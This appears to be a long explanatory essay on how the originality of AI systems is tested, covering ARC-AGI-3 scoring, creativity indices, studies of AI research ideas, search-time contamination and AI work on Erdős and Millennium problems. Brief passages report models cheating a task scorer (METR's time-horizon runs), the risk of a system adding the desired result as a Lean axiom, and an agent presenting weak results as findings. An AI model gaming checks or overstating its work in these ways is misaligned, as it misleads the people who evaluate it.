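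The scoring even discourages one form of originality. The paper gives the example of a level that takes people 20 actions and that a model finishes in two by using an exploit. Without a cap, the ratio of 10 would outweigh the rest of the score, so the cap credits the model with being only 15% more efficient than the baseline. The cap is a sensible guard against faults in the games. But finding a solution that the designer never thought of is arguably the most original thing a player can do in such a game, and a player who does so scores scarcely higher than one who plays a little better than average.

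Chollet said in the spring that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), Semafor reported in *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores rose rapidly within months. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the first AGI. ARC Prize accepted that the model had made meaningful progress but did not call it AGI, and Knoop wrote that evidence for that was still lacking. This is consistent with Chollet's earlier statement, which described rapid improvement only as progress towards AGI. The foundation had also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI.

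The best score on these games is 99.9%, so they can no longer distinguish between the strongest models, at least when the models' memory is preserved. ARC Prize has not replaced the games yet. In September it was considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves and whether they are capable of open-ended innovation. Tests of innovation will need a different scoring method, because a designer can't program the winning condition for an invention that nobody has thought of.

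## Judging the originality of open-ended work

Short stories and research proposals have no winning condition that a program can check, so testers either measure something they hope correlates with originality, such as unusual wording, or ask people or language models to judge the work.

### Unusual wording

The simplest measures look for word sequences that appear nowhere in a large collection of other texts. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, turned this idea into a score called the Creativity Index. They first choose a minimum length, L. A word in the text is unique if it does not belong to any run of L or more words that also occurs in the collection. The share of unique words is uniq(L), and the index adds up these shares over a range of lengths:

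Creativity Index = uniq(L) + uniq(L + 1) + uniq(L + 2) + …

For example, the sentence "The old tap whispered its grievances to the empty bath" has ten words. If the collection contains "the old tap" and "to the empty bath", but no other run of three or more words from the sentence except parts of these, then at a minimum length of three, the two runs cover seven words. Three words are unique, so the unique share is 0.3. At four, only "to the empty bath" counts, which leaves six unique words and a share of 0.6. At five, nothing matches and the share is 1. Over these three lengths, the index is 0.3 + 0.6 + 1 = 1.9, out of a possible 3. The sum needs a maximum length, because every text is entirely unique at lengths greater than its own. Lu and colleagues start at five words in their illustration, and one version of the index also counts close paraphrases as matches.

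Lu and colleagues gave stories, poems and speeches an originality index by comparing them with 900 million web documents. The average index of professional writers and historical figures was 66.2% higher than that of the language models of the time, which included ChatGPT and Llama 2. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative barely changed its index. But the index depends on the comparison documents, so a model that copied from a private archive would look original. For this reason, Lu and colleagues compared GPT-4's writing with text from other language models instead of the web documents.

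A more basic problem is that nonsense scores well. The sentence about the tap would probably get the full 3 points if its words were shuffled into "grievances bath the whispered empty to old its tap the". *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely unusual wording matches judged creativity in real prose. Twenty-six professional writers read passages of fiction closely. Half of the passages in the main study came from *The New Yorker* and half from two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2. The writers judged whether each marked phrase made sense on its own, fitted the context and seemed novel. A phrase counted as creative only if it met all three conditions.

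The study collected 8,618 ratings, and the writers called a phrase novel in only 7% of them. Among the phrases with the rarest word sequences (the top quarter), only about 9% of ratings counted the phrase as creative. The odds of a favourable judgement roughly doubled with each standard deviation of rarity, but rarity is still a poor guide to any particular phrase. A quarter of the creative phrases had wording that was less rare than average. One writer admired "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" because it was vivid and foreshadowed what was to come, though its word sequences are very ordinary. GPT-5, which the researchers tested on five passages, wrote of "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is extremely rare wording but did not fit its context.

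### Research ideas before and after the work

Experts can judge whether an idea makes sense as well as whether its wording is unusual. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reports the first large study in which experts judged research ideas from both people and an AI system. Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, wrote ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated others. Seventy-nine reviewers, who didn't know which ideas came from people, rated the system's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible.

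The same researchers then tested whether the ideas held up in practice. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one idea, which the team had assigned at random from the topics they preferred. There were 19 human ideas and 24 from the model. The participants spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about the results. Another 58 experts wrote 181 reviews of these projects, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives the average scores out of 10 before and after the work:

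| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the projects were carried out, the AI ideas lost significantly more points than the human ideas on all four criteria, but it is less certain that they ended up with lower scores. When Si and colleagues counted each project once, the human ideas' final lead could have been due to chance. When they counted each review separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on every criterion except novelty, but several reviews of the same project are not independent evidence.

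Most of the fall is easy to understand. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the experiments would succeed, while reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, the missing comparisons and the computing costs. The model had also earned credit for plans that were too expensive to carry out. Six of its proposals called for human raters, whom the researchers replaced with automated scoring, but leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusions.

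The lower novelty score is harder to explain, because the participants were not allowed to change the central method, and a failed experiment does not make a method less new. Perhaps reviewers who dislike a project mark it down on everything, since the finished projects' overall scores correlated closely with all their other scores. Or perhaps a finished paper describes the method so concretely that its resemblance to earlier work is easier to see. In either case, the first novelty scores partly measured the impression a proposal made. All of the ideas were about prompting language models, and the system that generated them used a model from 2024, so a newer system in another field might do better.

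### Looking for the source

Reviewers who rate an idea's novelty usually rely on what they remember. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead told 13 experts to assume that each of 50 documents was plagiarised and to look for its source. Of these documents, 36 were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with the software from the 2024 study, four were examples that the study had published, and ten were papers written by The AI Scientist, an automated research system.

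For 12 of the 50 documents (24%), the experts found earlier work that contained the same method or large parts of it, and the earlier authors agreed. The experts reported the same kind of overlap in another six documents, but nobody could reach the earlier authors to check. Including those six would bring the total to 36%. The experts rated only two documents as completely original.

One of the plagiarised proposals, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", was an example from the 2024 study. Each part of its method matched a part of a 2023 paper on estimating how confident a language model is in its answers. The proposal used different terms, such as "resonance graph" for what the paper called a weighted adjacency matrix (a table of how strongly items are connected). The reviewers in the 2024 study had not noticed. Reviewers who had never read the 2023 paper had no reason to search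 for it, and those who had might not have recognised the method under a new name. Blind review prevents prejudice for or against AI by hiding who wrote a proposal, but it does not show where the idea came from.

Reviewers who expect plagiarism may also overestimate it. In four cases, researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the expert's similarity score by two or more points on a five-point scale. Gupta and Pruthi did not have their experts examine human proposals in the same way, so we don't know whether 24% is unusually high. In five of the 12 confirmed cases, the proposal combined large parts of two or three earlier works. Boden would accept that such a combination can be creative, although it should still credit its sources.

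Software did not solve the problem. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write deliberately plagiarised versions of 480 papers, then tested whether various programs could detect the copying. When GPT-4o saw a proposal next to its source, it recognised 89% of the copies. When it had to find the source through an academic search engine, it caught 68.5%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 it was given. So the difficult step is finding the right paper to compare with. (All of the test proposals were copies, so the experiment cannot show how often these programs would accuse an original one.)

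### Automated judges

Expert reviews are slow, and several groups have tried to automate them. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, measure the variety of a model's ideas and the quality of its solutions separately. For variety, they ask the model for ten possible next steps and group those that mean the same thing. They then calculate the semantic entropy:

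H = −Σ P(c) · log P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c. Suppose the task is to fill a bath without using its taps. If all ten suggestions amount to carrying buckets, the entropy is 0. If half of the probability goes to buckets and half to a garden hose, it is 0.69. Ten different and equally likely ideas give the maximum, 2.30.

People compared three models on 50 practical puzzles that call for unusual uses of everyday objects, and chose which model had the broader range of ideas. Semantic entropy agreed with their choices moderately well, with a kappa of 0.56, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A simpler measure of how similar the suggestions were reached 0.49.

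But ideas can differ from one another and still all be old or useless. Vicuna 7B, a small model from 2023, had a higher semantic entropy than GPT-4o on these puzzles (2.19 against 2.08), although almost none of its solutions were effective. Tan and colleagues therefore had several copies of GPT-4o discuss each final solution and decide whether it was feasible, safe and effective. On 50 solutions, this panel agreed with the majority of five human annotators 84.7% of the time. Individual annotators agreed with that majority 80.0% to 84.7% of the time, even though their own votes helped decide it.

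The panel can thus replace a human annotator in judging whether such a solution works. To judge novelty, the team used a separate model, whose rankings of 30 solutions correlated well with people's (0.80). They also applied their framework to research ideas, but did not check those results against human judgement because the annotators would have needed specialist knowledge. They warn that an automated judge may dismiss an unconventional solution as infeasible. This would be a serious fault in a test of originality, because the most original solutions would be marked down most.

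*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether models can assess the novelty of research. It pairs 1,684 papers from a 2023 conference on natural language processing with what human reviewers wrote about each paper's novelty. A model received the novelty claims from a paper's introduction and wrote its own assessment. Even the best models covered only about a quarter of the points the reviewers made.

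The benchmark's measure of correctness compares only the proportions of positive, neutral and negative comments, so if a reviewer praises a paper's method and criticises its data, a model that does the reverse gets full marks. The researchers also report 78% agreement with people, but this figure concerns which of two models wrote the better assessment, not whether a paper was novel. The measure of relevance has a similar weakness, since human reviewers scored lower on it (2.79 out of 5) than most of the models did. Wu and colleagues explain that reviewers draw on their own knowledge instead of restating the introduction. Judging novelty requires that knowledge, because an introduction contains only what the authors claim is new. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites further evidence that reviews by language models concentrate on technical validity and address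 novelty less than expert reviews do.

### Whole projects

A proposal leaves out most of the work of research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead tested AI systems on whole projects, using two unpublished AI papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for computing. It also had full access to the internet, where the papers' findings had not yet appeared. The original papers' authors, who knew the questions best, then reviewed Claude's papers as they would a conference submission.

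The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They objected more to the choice of data and experiments, and to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, than to a lack of originality. Originality received the highest mark of any criterion in the first paper (3 out of 4) and the joint highest in the second (2 out of 4).

The run records show how this happened. The model did all the engineering without human help and proposed research directions much like the authors' own. But it tested them on small datasets it had made up or picked by hand, and presented weak negative results as findings. In both projects, it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours. It regularly asked other AI systems to review its drafts, and these reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections the authors later made. The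 model mostly responded by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach, and it finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

In these projects, finding a promising idea was easier for the model than testing it properly. Its ideas were similar to the authors', perhaps because it reasoned as experts do, or perhaps because those ideas were the obvious next steps for anyone who knew the published literature.

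The authors were not neutral judges. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this. They have released the reviews, along with the run records for the paper that is now public, so that other experts can check the verdict. They also repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures.

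### Few runs and hidden help

Two projects are very few, since a system that produced an acceptable paper half the time would still fail both a quarter of the time. But larger studies are expensive. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, their 43 projects and 181 reviews cost about $120,000, not counting computing.

Submitting AI papers to ordinary peer review is cheaper, but a developer can submit many and report only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits ten has a 65% chance of at least one acceptance. The developers of a later version of The AI Scientist avoided this problem by disclosing that they had submitted three papers to a workshop, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold. Luck also plays a large part in reviewers' decisions. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees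 disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

People may also contribute ideas that nobody records. Zochi, an automated research system, produced a paper that a major conference accepted in 2025, but people helped to prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped to answer the conference's reviewers. Readers of the paper cannot tell whether these people only improved the wording or also repaired the argument. Si and colleagues handled this better by having everyone who carried out an idea write down each change they wanted to make, and by checking that none altered the central method. The team also removed one project from the study because the idea was so vague that the participant had to fill in the method. Even so, the people running a test usually contribute the question, as Kirgis and colleagues did.

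### Answers found along the way

A system with internet access can find the answer while it works. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that Han and colleagues first formally described this problem in 2025. Han's group detected it by checking whether a system's searches led to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. This check misses answers on other sites, and a link to a benchmark does not prove that the system saw an answer.

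Wang and colleagues gave six sets of medical questions to Tongyi Deep Research, an open system that searches the web, and used another model to judge whether the pages it opened contained the answers. Checked against human labels on one of the sets, this method found 83.3% of the leaked answers and produced no false positives. On MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, the system opened pages containing the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another set.

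The effect on scores is less clear. Wang and colleagues estimate it at up to 4 percentage points on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. This matches the gap between the system's overall score there (24.8%) and its score on questions where its searches found no suspicious links (20.8%). But the system found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, which can have added at most about 2 points. The rest of the gap may be due to a difference in difficulty between the two groups of questions.

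A tester can block the pages that contain the answers to exam questions. Blocking pages is much harder for research, because research requires reading earlier work and nobody knows in advance which page holds the decisive idea. Wang and colleagues recommend recording every search the system runs and every page it opens. An expert could then compare the final idea with what the system had read. Gupta and Pruthi's experts made a similar comparison without such a record.

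### When the system exploits the scorer

A system can also score highly by exploiting how a test is marked instead of doing the intended work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if runs that cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Deciding how to count such runs is harder in an open-ended task, where no list of permitted methods separates a cheat from an original shortcut.

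## Unsolved problems as tests

An unsolved problem has no answer key for a developer to obtain and, apparently, no solution for a model to recall. Many people therefore treat a solution to one as proof that an AI system can be original. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody has solved the problem.
2. Therefore no solution was in the model's training data.
3. The system's solution is correct.
4. Therefore the solution is original.

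Most of the examples come from mathematics, because mathematicians keep lists of open problems and can usually agree on whether a proof is correct.

### What "open" means on a list

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI joked that GPT-5 had "solved" problem 339 by finding a 20-year-old solution. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts how the claim then grew. Bubeck's colleague Mark Sellke reported that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president of science, then described these as solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, which, as The Decoder notes, sounded as if GPT-5 had produced the proofs itself. Bloom objected that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't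 know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed, and Weil deleted his post.

The status of these problems was already changing often. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, sometimes because somebody had rediscovered or verified a years-old solution.

The mathematician Terence Tao started a public record of what AI has contributed to the Erdős problems. It lists separately the solutions AI wrote, the old solutions AI found, joint work with people, and computer-checked versions of known proofs. It also notes whether a later search found earlier work on the same problem. In the months after the GPT-5 episode, AI tools helped move about 100 problems to the "solved" column, mostly by searching the literature. The risk of missing an old solution is greatest for obscure problems. A forgotten paper could easily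 have settled a question that Erdős asked once in passing, but probably not one on which dozens of specialists have published partial results.

### Old methods in new solutions

Even if nobody has solved a problem, a model's training data may contain most of the solution. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which Tao treats contamination of open problems as a matter of degree. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from the literature. Towards the other end, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can count as legitimate research. Adamczewski and Bloom add that a small, overlooked change to an existing method may be enough to solve a famous problem.

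One of the most celebrated AI results of 2026 falls between these ends. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than *n*. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this. According to OpenAI, the key ingredients came from algebraic number theory, a very different part of mathematics. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the tools were known but their use on this problem appears to be new, and Bubeck said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". By Boden's standard, such a combination of familiar ideas is creative. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suspects that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture. If she is right, part of the model's advantage was that it looked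 for a counterexample.

Knowing the whole proof isn't always enough to judge whether it is original. The Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962 is that a network of *n* points with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 links must contain every possible tree on *k* points, where a tree is a connected network without loops. GPT-6 Astra proved it during Adamczewski and Bloom's tests, with an argument they call "surprisingly short and elegant".

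The proof calculates a total and then bounds it. For each of the n! possible orders of the n points, it counts the points linked to the first one, then adds up these counts. A link is counted whenever one of its two ends comes first, which happens in 2(n − 1)! orders, so the m links give a total of 2m(n − 1)!. A separate argument, which builds the tree step by step, shows that the total is at most (k − 2)n! if the network does not contain the tree. Dividing both by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so any network with more links than this contains the tree.

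Counting in two ways is a standard technique in this field, and the training data would contain many examples of it. Mathematicians had apparently missed the right thing to count for six decades. Specialists will have to decide whether finding it was a significant new idea or a clever use of an old one, and they may need time. Astra also proved problem 571. Bloom considers that proof the most difficult of the five Astra found, and nobody yet knows how it relates to the substantial earlier work on the problem.

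### First Proof

Researchers can also test a model on questions that they have answered but not published. In *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. According to an article from the United Nations University, the answers had never appeared online or in talks, but the systems could search the internet. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that entrants had a week.

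Each question in this design has a proof of known length, so a failure can't be due to the question being impossible, as it could be with a truly unsolved problem. But someone has already had the idea that solves it, so a success is new only to the system. The questions also had to have short proofs, which rules out much of what mathematicians do.

The first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading scheme, and Abouzaid and colleagues did not yet call it a benchmark. Companies ran their own models and published the results. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI describes attempts on all ten questions and acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reports that, after hearing from experts, the company believed at least five of its proofs were correct.

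For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, two or three to each, in a double-blind process like that of a journal. They judged correctness, novelty, clarity and the accuracy of citations, and could ask for minor or major revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof.

News reports gave different results. Nature gave the best system 6 out of 10. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests AI on unpublished mathematics problems* reported seven solved problems, but counted every problem that at least one of the four systems solved. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* wrote that the best model got "six or seven" basically right. That uncertainty is probably due to the grading, since graders have to decide whether a proof that needs revision passes. The disagreement over one problem matters less than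 the small size of the test, because a score of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

### What a Lean proof establishes

Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or a model can write a proof that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects it otherwise, so nobody has to trust the model. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

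Small differences between a formal statement and the original problem are easy to miss. Lean's whole numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a formula with a subtraction can mean something different in Lean than on paper. The original question may also be ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent attempted 353 formal statements drawn from Erdős problems and resolved nine. The nine statements came from seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously solved only four of those problems. Problem 741 is about the density of a set, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. This share may not approach a single value as one counts higher, so mathematicians have several definitions of density. The agent disproved the claim for one definition and proved it for a second, and the claim is still open for a third.

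A system under pressure to succeed might also cheat, for instance by adding the desired result as an axiom or by changing a definition until the theorem becomes trivial. A program called Comparator guards against this by accepting a proof only if the statement and all the definitions behind it are identical to a trusted copy and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

A valid Lean proof may also differ from the paper published with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, although Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. Readers therefore cannot assume that Lean has checked the ideas in the paper. Lean also does not check whether a theorem is new.

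Writing a Lean proof can take far more work than finding the argument. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture was 18 pages, but its Lean version was 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The Lean version was so much longer mainly because the paper could cite a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain.

### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

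Tao's lecture also criticised the evidence from AI companies for reporting successes and not failures, and for leaving the costs and the amount of human help unclear. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch launched in September 2026, addresses these complaints. Unlike the original FrontierMath, it is public. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems that were open in August, picking those he thought the most difficult and interesting. Each had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. (The 68 come from 65 problems. One problem, for example, asks whether a certain number is 5, 6 or 7, and supplies three conjectures.)

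A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, which ends when it has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. It has no human help or internet access, but it can read an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Epoch ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra along with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5. Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

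Epoch lowered the score from three to two after correcting the costs. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used Sol's, which were about half as high, and the attempts that reached the limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Epoch therefore counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded a $405 solution to problem 1.

Epoch then made further attempts with the same version of Astra, with larger budgets and different software. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68:

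| Problem | Subject | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproof | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring infinite networks | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Primes that divide sums of pairs | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees in networks (Erdős–Sós) | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Growth rates of networks that avoid a pattern | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

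Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. No two subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} have the same sum. The same is true of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The fractions for these two sets are 8/16 and 7/16, and mathematicians had found sets with fractions as low as about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be as close to zero as one likes, so the answer is no.

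The repeated attempts make luck an unlikely explanation for the score of two against none. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so a model of equal ability would almost certainly have solved them too. Bloom's first impression is that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and so do the four proofs of problem 126. This variety is some evidence against recall, because a model that had memorised a single hidden solution would be more likely to repeat it. The two disproofs of problem 1, though, seem to be essentially the same.

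Astra also made 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems, two to five on each, and solved none. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the cost at roughly $10,000 per solution in the benchmark run. The five solutions cost a few hundred dollars each, and seeing only those would give a very different impression of what Astra could do. Someone who tried problem 548 only once would probably have reported that Astra could not solve it.

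An announcement that lists only successes leaves out this information. Suppose two companies each announce ten solved problems, but one tried 20 and the other 5,000. The first company's system will probably be useful on the next problem, and the second's almost certainly won't. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, listed only successes. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged failed attempts on other major problems, but the company did not disclose how many.

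The number of attempts also affects how much to trust proofs that no computer has checked. If a system tries 4,000 problems, fails on 3,600, and produces a convincing but wrong proof in 1% of those failures, its apparent successes will include 36 wrong proofs.

A FrontierMath Erdős score may understate a model's mathematical ability, because a model can find a proof but its budget can run out while it is translating the proof into Lean. The test also becomes less useful as its problems are solved, because the solutions can enter the training data of new models. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This has not affected the scores so far, since no model that Epoch has tested has a published knowledge cutoff later than June. For models with later cutoffs, Epoch can drop the problems solved before the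 cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

### OpenAI's October releases

Many of those 17 solutions came from OpenAI. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 sets of related results. This time it also reported how many problems the model had attempted, which was about 4,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 sets and special cases for another 27%. Only 21% are counterexamples, so most needed a general argument.

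If each set answers one problem, the success rate is about 9% (372 out of 4,000), or about 6% counting only full solutions. Neither figure is exact, because OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the model may have solved others. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the average result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. The model attempted nearly 11 problems for every published result, so the cost per published result would be about ten times as high if failures cost as much as successes.

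Some of the manuscripts have been checked much more thoroughly than others. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing a count by Retraction Watch, reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three papers, because a sign error in one also affected the other two, and revised 14 more. OpenAI warns that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

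Two of the best-known results show the difference. One paper proves that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8; these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Its Lean proof has a nine-line statement that uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mismatch. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, so its originality is debatable even though nobody had expected the result. The other paper claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two further results from the same release that nobody had confirmed, and an error in either could invalidate it.

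Outsiders also can't tell how much a person contributed to most of the results, because OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of them.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results and released each in a different way, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The first is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how waves behave. OpenAI says the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space a thin needle needs to point in every direction. Mathematicians had settled that conjecture only up to three dimensions. OpenAI made the manuscript public and left researchers to examine and explain it.

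The second result concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A typical problem it covers is to find values that satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables. The hypothesis is that the worst-case time to do this grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI claims its model found a faster algorithm, which would make the hypothesis false and undermine hundreds of papers that rely on it. The manuscript and a Lean proof are public. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, a group that includes Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, is to verify and explain the argument. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, reported on 27 October that independent examination was still under way.

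The third claim is the hardest to assess because OpenAI has not published the proof. OpenAI says its model has rigorously proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, exists mathematically. This is part of a Millennium Prize problem, which also asks for a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. Five physicists hold the 1,147-page proof and want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. Until then, other mathematicians cannot even check which theorem the model has proved. An advisory panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted objected to giving selected people early access, arguing that this can bias who reviews a result and lend it their prestige. The panel recommended publishing such work in scientific repositories, with Lean proofs and information about how the company chose the problems.

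## Disputed discoveries and the question of where the ideas came from

A solution to an open problem can be correct and appear in no published work, yet still depend on someone's unpublished idea. In August and September 2026, researchers raised this possibility about three AI discoveries. In each case, they had discussed their unfinished work with a product of the company that announced the result. None of them could determine from outside the company whether those discussions had affected the result.

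### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water or air moves. For a fluid of density 1, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time, which they call a blowup. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for the answer since 2000. A winner can prove that no blowup ever happens without an outside force, or give an example of one, in which case the rules allow a force as long as it is smooth.

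OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) gives the example of a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett (2026) calls the paper's use of a force a controversial loophole, though the official problem description has always permitted it.

The general method was already public. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to the 2021 doctoral dissertation of Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his later work with his supervisor, Diego Córdoba. They construct an infinite sequence of layers, each of which is a well-behaved solution, and combine them into a new solution that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations with the viscosity set to zero. But the force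 in their example was too rough to satisfy the prize rules. Smooth pieces can add up to something rough, as in the series

sin(x) + sin(4x)/2 + sin(16x)/4 + sin(64x)/8 + …

Each wave is smooth, but the sum of the waves is so jagged that it has no slope at any point. If the waves shrank much faster, the sum would be smooth. For fluids, the remaining task was to keep the total force smooth without losing the blowup.

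Two groups then managed this step. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working in his spare time, had spent most of a year on the approach, using Claude and Codex heavily. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, dates their breakthrough to 15 August. Late on 7 September they published a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations and two related systems. OpenAI's announcement came about 12 hours later and covered the full Navier–Stokes problem, which the pair had not solved.

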